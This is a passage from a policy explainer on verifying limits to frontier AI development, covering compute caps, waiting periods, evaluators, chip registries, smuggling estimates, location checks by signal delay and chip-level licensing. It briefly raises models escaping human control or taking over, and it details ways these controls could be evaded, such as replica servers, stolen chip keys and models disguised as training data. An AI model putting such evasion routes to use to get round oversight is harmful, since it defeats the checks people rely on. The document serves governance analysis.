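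Measurements made in good faith can also conflict. IFP reported in August that Anthropic's tests showed AI progress speeding up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Both groups had good access to current models, and no treaty depended on the answer. Two rival governments would find it much harder to agree that a model had passed a threshold, especially if one of them would then have to stop work.

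Rules on automated research have a different problem, which is that the work they cover can be hard to identify. Amodei describes a spectrum from AI models that write code for filtering data, which Anthropic has used for years, to models that build their own successors without any human understanding. An inspector who sees a model writing code may not be able to tell whether the program will serve customers or train a stronger model. Reading the code and the researchers' plans would help, but companies guard both closely.

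Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the hours, the model and the data. The company would then sort the jobs, partly by hand and partly with AI, into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. An independent auditor would check the result before the company published its totals. Safety research that also made models more capable would count towards the cap. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary between the two categories is hard to define and that there are many edge cases.

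Such records would also be needed for a waiting period. Without them, a company could obey the rule on most of its chips and secretly use the new model for research on the rest. But companies would be tempted to misreport their compute use. In the full version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could really be using 21%.

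A compute limit is easiest to check when it ignores the purpose of the work. An auditor can confirm a cap on total chips without looking at any code, but such a cap also restricts harmless uses. Lifland and colleagues propose a compromise for safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results, with limited exceptions, and would not have to judge whether the work was really about safety. The publication requirement would discourage the company from using the compute allotted to safety research to get ahead of competitors.

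Evidence of safety is the least settled part. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and wait for outside auditors to accept it. Westover objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to judge without a principled basis, under great pressure to approve. The review may also come too late, since someone could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making one, before the company asked to release it.

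### What companies and the White House have done

Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, the only one of Amodei's three steps that has started in earnest. It has also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed a training run. Parekh says the company delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

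These steps would cause only short delays. In Lifland's model, a sustained 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay in pre-training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Even the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first milestone by only about two months and the second by about three and a half to five, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, so they show only the rough scale of each measure's effect.

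The US government has opted for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, a future law could build on the work of auditors who already know the firms. But the deadlines don't limit training or impose a waiting time.

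### Who would police the companies

Much of the criticism concerns who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that an industry should not design its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

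Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who sit beside its staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the AI industry's funders match the salaries, the evaluators depend on those funders for their pay.

Amodei's November principles would address some of this by making evaluators' access a legal requirement and giving the government power to block a model. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic decides how much its evaluators see. A law could also have the government choose and pay the evaluators, and require them to wait before joining a company they have inspected.

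Critics on the other side fear regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford risk assessments and auditors more easily than newcomers can, and a company that already meets the law's requirements gains an advantage over rivals that do not. Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare most small companies. Westover also warns that auditors of safety cases could favour one company over another, or approve them all while they continue dangerously. A fixed number, such as nine months or 15%, leaves officials less room for favouritism, though companies would still lobby over the number.

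Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which can leave customers paying more for less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

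Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but then each has to worry that the others will not follow. A law that binds them all would solve both problems. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

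### Whether pacing is too weak

Supporters of a halt think these plans would leave the world in nearly as much danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. The second figure was 50 before Häggström read about the 14-day wait. Even holding back six generations of models for 14 days each would add only 12 weeks. Mowshowitz agrees with several of Amodei's legal proposals but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and doubts that racing ahead to set an example is worth the risk.

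Grace (2026) argues more generally, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, that if the danger is extinction, stopping too little is far worse than stopping too much, and that a society that had halted AI would be unlikely to forget its benefits and never start again. This argument is persuasive for a halt that works, but less so for one that collapses and ends in a burst of progress. Leicht considers it a blunder to stop and then restart from a worse position.

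Pacing rules can also be stricter without becoming a permanent ban. An agency could extend Amodei's wait from 90 days to nine months, and Lifland and colleagues' first option would stop all improvement of frontier models until better rules were ready. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming development only if China refused. Larsen and Dean expect the year gained by their 15% cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to put a more durable agreement in place, either Plan A or MIRI's halt.

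## Counting AI chips and confirming where they are

Plan A and MIRI's halt would both start with an inventory of AI chips, and so would any rule that caps the compute of a company or a country. MIRI recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of data centres, because many data centres do no AI training and the chips come from so few suppliers. The bookkeeping is like a warehouse's. For each country, on any date:

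**chips that should be present = chips declared at the start + new chips made + chips brought in − chips sent out − chips destroyed**

Inspectors compare this figure with the number of chips they find. A shortfall means chips have left without a record. A surplus means someone failed to report a delivery or left chips out of the first declaration. The comparison will not reveal a chip that was never recorded and is kept in a building inspectors never visit.

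### The opening declaration and the registry

Each government would first list the model, serial number, owner and site of every chip on its territory. This list would be the least reliable part of the count, because nobody tracked most of these chips when they were sold. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect that finding existing chips would take a mixture of self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would be less reliable than controlling new chips at the factory.

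Other governments can check a declaration against the manufacturers' sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes). Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The comparison does not show where those chips went, and nobody has proved in court that they reached China.

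Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that US export filings show the total a customer has received over the years, but not what is in the customer's building today. They propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. An international registry would need the same information from every party, including on chips that never cross a border.

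The registry also needs a dependable way to recognise each chip, because a serial number on a sticker is easy to copy. Recent AI chips hold a private cryptographic key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. The registry stores a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. As long as the private key stays secret, a valid signature shows that the message came from the registered chip.

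### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are easier to count because inspectors at TSMC's factories and packaging plants could register each one as it passed its final test. They would have to watch the testing closely, because the number of working chips varies from wafer to wafer and a manufacturer could report good chips as rejects. Inspectors could also check the count against memory deliveries. Each chip design uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so if a plant received enough stacks for a million chips and reported making 900,000, inspectors would ask to see the rest.

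Verifiers would also need to know who had ordered the chips. In June 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS noted that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, which US rules were supposed to prevent (CNAS, 2025). An accurate count at the factory would not have revealed an order placed under a false name.

A chip may pass through several companies after it leaves the factory. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the final customer and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors that supply a large network of resellers. The simplest safeguard is to require both the sender and the recipient to report every transfer, and to investigate when only one report arrives. Avellar and Grunewald would also have auditors trace a random sample of chips through licences, carriers' tracking data and warehouse records.

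Document checks can't catch all smuggling. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and that 400 chips got there. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, so someone has to inspect the chips as well.

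### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector who visits a data centre can read serial numbers from the racks and compare them with the registry. Prosecutors in the 2026 Super Micro case alleged that smugglers evaded such a check. The defendants had allegedly already sent the real servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A better check is to switch on a sample of the chips and have each one sign a fresh message.

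Video inspections are cheaper, but the footage can be faked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors direct the camera live and ask staff to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. They also propose random return requests, which would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a specified chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, leaving little time to fetch it from another country. Under a treaty, a jointly run office could replace the embassy. The burden on owners should be small, because they replace faulty chips anyway. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 GPUs, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year.

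Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. Suppose that 1% of the chips in a registry are missing from their declared locations, and inspectors pick 300 entries at random. Each chip they pick has a 99% chance of being present, so the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is almost the same whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or ten million.

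But 1% of a registry of two million chips is 20,000 chips. Epoch AI's middle estimates put China's total at around two million H100-equivalents. The table shows how many random checks give a 95% chance of finding a gap in a registry that size.

| Share missing | Number missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 30,000 |

If the chips were H100s, fewer than 400 checks would be enough to catch a gap as large as the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. But 2,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would take only about two weeks to exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, so a treaty with that limit would need at least 3,000 checks. That is still manageable, particularly if the chips can be checked remotely.

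The calculation assumes that inspectors choose chips from the whole registry. If they visit a few buildings and check many chips in each, an owner who has emptied a different building will go undetected. The calculation also assumes that nobody can move chips into place before the visit and that the inspectors cannot be fooled. If replica chips passed inspection half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of detecting the 1% gap.

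Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as having broken and been replaced. If 0.45% of chips are replaced each year and the registry is updated every 90 days, as in MIRI's draft, about 0.11% of chips could have been replaced since the last update. A sample of 300 would then include at least one of them more than a quarter of the time. Inspectors who find a chip missing should therefore ask to see the broken one before they accuse anyone.

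### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between visits, the chips can help to confirm their own location. The method needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and works in four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has not used before, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
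4. The landmark multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark server receives the chip's reply one millisecond after sending its request, the signal travelled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is within 150 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables seldom run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each further millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. The limit for each landmark defines a circle around it, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

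*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts the typical precision at country level, although a landmark very close to the chip can give a much more precise location. Country-level precision is often enough for export controls. For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. Near a border, officials would need landmarks much closer to the declared sites.

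An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a slow reply should count as a failed check, not as evidence that the chip is far away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders could use fast private fibre to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This would work against a system that converts delay into distance using ordinary internet speeds, but not against one that uses the speed of light. The speed-of-light limit is looser for any given delay, however, so it requires more landmarks. They cite modest cost estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks.

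Theft of the private key is a more serious problem. Someone who extracted it could put a decoy with the key near the landmark and take the real chip anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its current key protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, such as those a laboratory might carry out with ion beams or laser microscopes. A government would have this equipment, though a smuggler with a few hundred chips might not. An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify the timings directly.

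Even a perfect location check does not reveal who is using a chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia sends the same response whether it is serving a local hospital or training a model for a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. Epoch AI notes that current US rules generally permit such rentals. A chip also cannot respond while it is switched off or in a crate, so the check does not detect theft between the factory and the data centre until the chip fails to appear.

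### Tests on real chips and Nvidia's software

Published tests cover parts of the method. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the distance limits on a rented cloud GPU. The system measured signal delays to probes at registered locations, used each delay to draw a circle around the probe, and rejected any claimed location outside the area where the circles overlapped. Of the 169 probes that responded, one replied in under a millisecond, too fast for its registered distance, because its operator had registered the wrong location. The system discarded that probe because it conflicted with the others, but the case shows that the probes' registered locations also need checking.

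Tee and Happel tested a possible solution to the problem of stolen keys. Every chip leaves the factory slightly different, and these differences affect which part of the chip updates a counter first when many parts try at once. The resulting pattern serves as a fingerprint. They ran their program on 24 Nvidia H200s, ten times for each of two starting numbers, and compared later runs with those already on file. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

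Twenty-four chips is a small sample for a registry of millions, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that the fingerprints survive ageing, transport and changes in temperature. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, enough to make the distance estimate uncertain by more than 4,000 km. For now, the fingerprint is better suited to confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than to measuring its distance.

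Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers can choose whether to use it, and it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The software will not catch smugglers who leave it off, but a government could make it a condition of sale. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster recalled company representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

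### The Chip Security Act

Those requirements come from the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop chips being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 8 December, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the newly released text of the defence bill required businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirms that the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act. It was not yet law as of 8 December.

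Congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) set out a detailed version for the defence bill in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, although the December wording may differ. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a way to check whether exported AI chips had been diverted. Signal-delay checks would qualify, but so would periodic inspections or a trusted American company's statement that all its chips were accounted for. The amendment would not direct the department to require physical changes to the chips or a "kill switch" that could disable them.

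The bill would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that the bill's deadline was extended from 180 days to a year. Both criticisms look sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day, and exporters could ship many untracked chips in the extra six months.

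The bill has a bigger gap as a basis for an international agreement, because Huizenga's version would not require tracking of chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute has gone. China would be very unlikely to accept a registry that listed its chips but not America's. The system would still give governments practice with landmarks and records. Shepardson and Freifeld quote a former White House official as saying that the defence bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would cover some of the rentals that location checks miss.

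### How many chips smugglers have moved

Any opening declaration by China would have to include chips smuggled into the country. Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach its middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of these chips.

The first begins with alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it, assuming that only about a quarter of diversion has come to light. This gave an estimate of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

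The second calculation is based on the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, which Epoch AI estimated at 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist made the first for CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk made the second.

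| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap between the ranges is weaker support than it seems because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from the same work. All three also depend on how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. The amounts are uncertain even in known cases. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but explicitly state in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has used Chinese government records and Southeast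 Asian trade data to trace three likely routes, one of them direct purchases by universities and research institutions. More such work could narrow the range.

If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the United States could not tell from Epoch AI's figures whether the declaration was complete or omitted more than a million. An omission that large would equal about 80 times the capacity of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Selling these chips is legal within China, so Beijing could ask owners to register them without exposing the owners to punishment at home. But American investigators could use the entries to learn which smuggling routes had worked. If the United States promised not to use the declarations in export-control cases, honest answers would be more likely, though American prosecutors would have to give up some cases.

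### Chips made in China

Tracking American-designed chips would leave out Huawei's Ascend chips, which need no American export licence. This gap in coverage is limited for now. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes a former US official as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the lead will grow to seventeen times by 2027. But even at one-fifth of the computing power, 100,000 Huawei chips would equal 20,000 of the best American ones, though they would use more electricity.

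Closing the gap would require inspectors in China's chip factories and packaging plants, with the same powers as those at TSMC. They would register new chips as they left the line and compare the totals with deliveries of wafers and memory. Chips made before the inspectors arrived would be harder to verify. Other governments could estimate past output from factory records and equipment purchases, but a 5% error on a million chips would be 50,000 chips. Without access to the factories, they would be relying on the kind of outside estimates that have produced such wide ranges for smuggling.

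Huawei's growth could also weaken the tracking of American chips. Buyers who dislike location checks, which Chinese officials already suspect of being a back door, could buy from Huawei instead. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and enough untracked foreign chips were on the market. An agreement that applied the same rules to Nvidia and Huawei would remove that reason for a waiver, but China would have to consent before any Ascend chips entered the registry.

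## Building limits into the chips

A chip in the registry will still run any job it is given, even if it has gone missing. A hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a feature built into an AI chip or attached to it, could change that by reporting on the chip's use or limiting it. Proposals range from a meter that needs regular renewal to a second processor that checks each job against rules agreed by several governments.

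### Licences that run out

A chip's owner can block a remote "off" signal because the owner controls the cables. Offline licensing avoids this problem by making the chip stop working unless someone keeps renewing its licence. It is called "offline" because the chip can check a licence without being connected to the issuer.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could install through firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip's basic functions. It has four steps:

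1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence. This is a small file, signed with a regulator's private key, that names the chip, carries a serial number and grants a certain amount of use.
2. The chip checks the signature, the chip's name and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before. If it finds no valid licence, it does no computing.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
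4. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about a week. The owner could receive it by email and carry it into a data centre with no internet connection.

Remote disabling then needs no extra mechanism. The issuer stops sending licences, and the chips stop when their allowances run out. With week-long licences, that could take a week, or ten weeks if the owner has saved up ten spare licences. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the chip has sent signed proof that it used the old ones.

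Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip would fall back to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, instead of stopping completely. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 to test how well restricting a chip's memory system would slow it. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a millisecond. Regulators could use this to slow a suspicious site while they investigated. But the restrictions that most slowed a model's reading of a prompt had little effect on how fast it wrote the answer, and vice versa. The simulations also covered only inference, so they do not show how well the method would slow training.

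An allowance measured in clock cycles applies to any work the chip does. A chip with a week's licence can be used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions. To limit training in particular, the chips have to measure more than time.

### Counting operations across many chips

A licence can only limit something the hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time, as *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) points out. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic. But one chip's total reveals little about a training run. Each of the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B performed about 2.3 × 10^21 operations, well below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report. Someone has to add up the operations performed by all the chips that contributed to a model, without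 relying on the owner to identify them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sending the counts along with the data. Each chip would have a trusted component, which they call an interlock, on the path that its data takes in and out:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock gives its chip a new identity and sets its count to zero.
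2. As the chip works, the interlock records the number of operations.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every chip that has contributed so far and how much.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate states how many operations could have contributed to it.

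Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange during training.

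Data from outside the cluster creates a loophole in this method. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, disguise it as training data, and load it into a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data or that the chips accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or more than two years. This would hinder a developer in a race but wouldn't stop one willing to wait. It would also hold up honest developers who wanted to train on last week's data, unless auditors could approve the data quickly.

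### Keeping clusters small

Governments could also limit how many chips can work together. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange results, so slow connections greatly hinder training, but a small group of chips can still run many existing models. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes a second. Ansari describes a proposal to cap this speed at 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips. The proposal grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. For a model with 405 billion weights, one training step produces about 810 gigabytes of corrections, at two bytes per weight. Sending them over one link would take 0.9 seconds at full speed and 13.5 minutes at the capped speed.

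Encryption could limit which chips can share data. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the owner first declares which chips will exchange data. Each chip's trusted component then requests permission from an outside authority to contact the others. If the authority agrees, the component creates a random key and sends it only to the approved chips. It uses that key to encrypt everything that leaves its own chip, so chips outside the group cannot read the data. If the authority approved groups of no more than 64 H100s, each group would need about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak performance.

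However, developers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest of these models are one-fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so a limit on connection speed would still seriously hinder frontier training, though probably less over time. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing. He gives connection limits built into chips the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative".

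A developer could also train several smaller networks separately and combine them, each handling a different kind of question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a chip cannot easily tell whether the network it is training is complete or part of a larger system. The paper predicts that a combined system would perform worse than a single large model, so it recommends setting the limits somewhat lower to compensate.

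### Three designs

Licensing and metering need circuits that the owner cannot easily bypass. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling a small but essential task, such as directing data left or right. A block would generate a random number, wait for the licence issuer to sign it, and check the signature before adding to the block's allowance. The signature acts as a licence for that number only, so nobody can reuse it. When the allowance reached zero, the block would stop doing its task and the chip's results would become useless.

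Security engineers usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Here an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks would also take up very little space. Each needs just under 40,000 transistors, so the cost of 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is:

**10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5% of the chip's transistors**

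The engineering would cost more than that figure suggests, because designers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits around the rest of the chip, and a faulty block could stop a chip that had a valid licence. Owners of secret projects might also worry about the random numbers that leave the chip, because a dishonest manufacturer could hide stolen data in them. If each of 10,000 blocks sent 16 bytes, the chip would send out 160 kilobytes per renewal.

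The second design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, from a three-part study that Britain's research agency ARIA commissioned. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit in a sealed enclosure with one or more AI chips, and all data entering or leaving would pass through it. The processor could run ordinary programs, so it could check far more complicated rules than a security block could, and governments could update those rules. The enclosure would have to resist physical attack by a government, which is hard to achieve.

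The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters and add logic that stops the chip at a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this option the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because engineers designed the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them.

| Design | What it could control | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Whether the chip works at all | An attacker must defeat thousands of circuits | Requires a new chip design, and as proposed cannot distinguish between jobs |
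| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Individual jobs, total operations, connections | Can check complex rules and receive new ones | Everything depends on one processor and its enclosure |
| Adapted counters | Amount of work per chip | Uses circuits that already exist | Easiest to tamper with |

Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. That seems sensible, but a treaty would then depend on the more difficult technology.

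### How FlexHEG would check a job

Suppose that several governments agree to allow training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP. A guarantee processor could check a job in these steps:

1. The governments sign the rule, and the processor installs it after checking their signatures.
2. The developer declares the job as a "compute graph", a list of mathematical operations and data transfers in the order they happen. The developer can submit the whole list in advance or declare each operation as it occurs. Many current models need the second method because they send different words to different parts of the network, so nobody knows the exact path beforehand.
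3. The processor checks the list against the rule, for example by adding up the operations.
4. As the job runs, the processor repeats randomly chosen operations and compares its results with the AI chip's. Encrypted connections confirm where the data went.
5. If everything matches, the processor signs a statement that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP. This reveals neither the exact total nor the model's design. If something does not match, the processor withholds the statement or stops the job, depending on the agreement.

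As with random inspections of chips, 300 checks in step 4 would very probably expose a list that misdescribed 1% of the operations. A developer who disguised a large training run as customer service would probably have to misdescribe far more than 1%.

Scale is a bigger difficulty. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second to the list, so 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte every second. No single processor could keep up for long, so each would have to check part of the job and share a summary with the others. The log of operations is an example of how to do this for a simple total, but more complicated rules would need their own methods.

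Chips cannot check compliance with some rules. A model searching for flaws in software may do the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. David Dalrymple, who originated FlexHEG, hoped that chips could enforce international rules on their own, so that no authority would have to know who owned the chips or where they were. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Nobody can define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to test, and inspectors would still have to visit the chips to look for tampering. Governments would therefore need the registry as well.

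### Reporting a breach or preventing it

If an agreement uses chips only to verify compliance, a government can still exceed a training limit, but its chips can no longer produce valid evidence that it complied. The other governments would notice and decide how to respond, and they could abandon the limit too. If the chips also enforce the limit by blocking forbidden jobs, the government would first have to defeat the controls or build new chips without them.

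*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) favours prevention because punishment is no use after a catastrophe. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says that an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable. If one government secretly found a way around the controls, they would still bind its rivals' chips. If that government also had a veto over rule changes, it could keep those limits in place. If the chips didn't enforce the rules, rivals could respond immediately, so a government would gain less from cheating first.

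Their argument assumes that a cheat could not do decisive damage within hours, before anyone responded. They thought such rapid damage implausible in April 2025, but that judgment is less certain now that AI systems find and exploit security flaws on their own.

Enforcement has a clear advantage over reporting when chips disappear. A government could claim that smugglers had taken 20,000 chips, then use them in secret. Those chips would send no reports, but they would stop working when their licences ran out.

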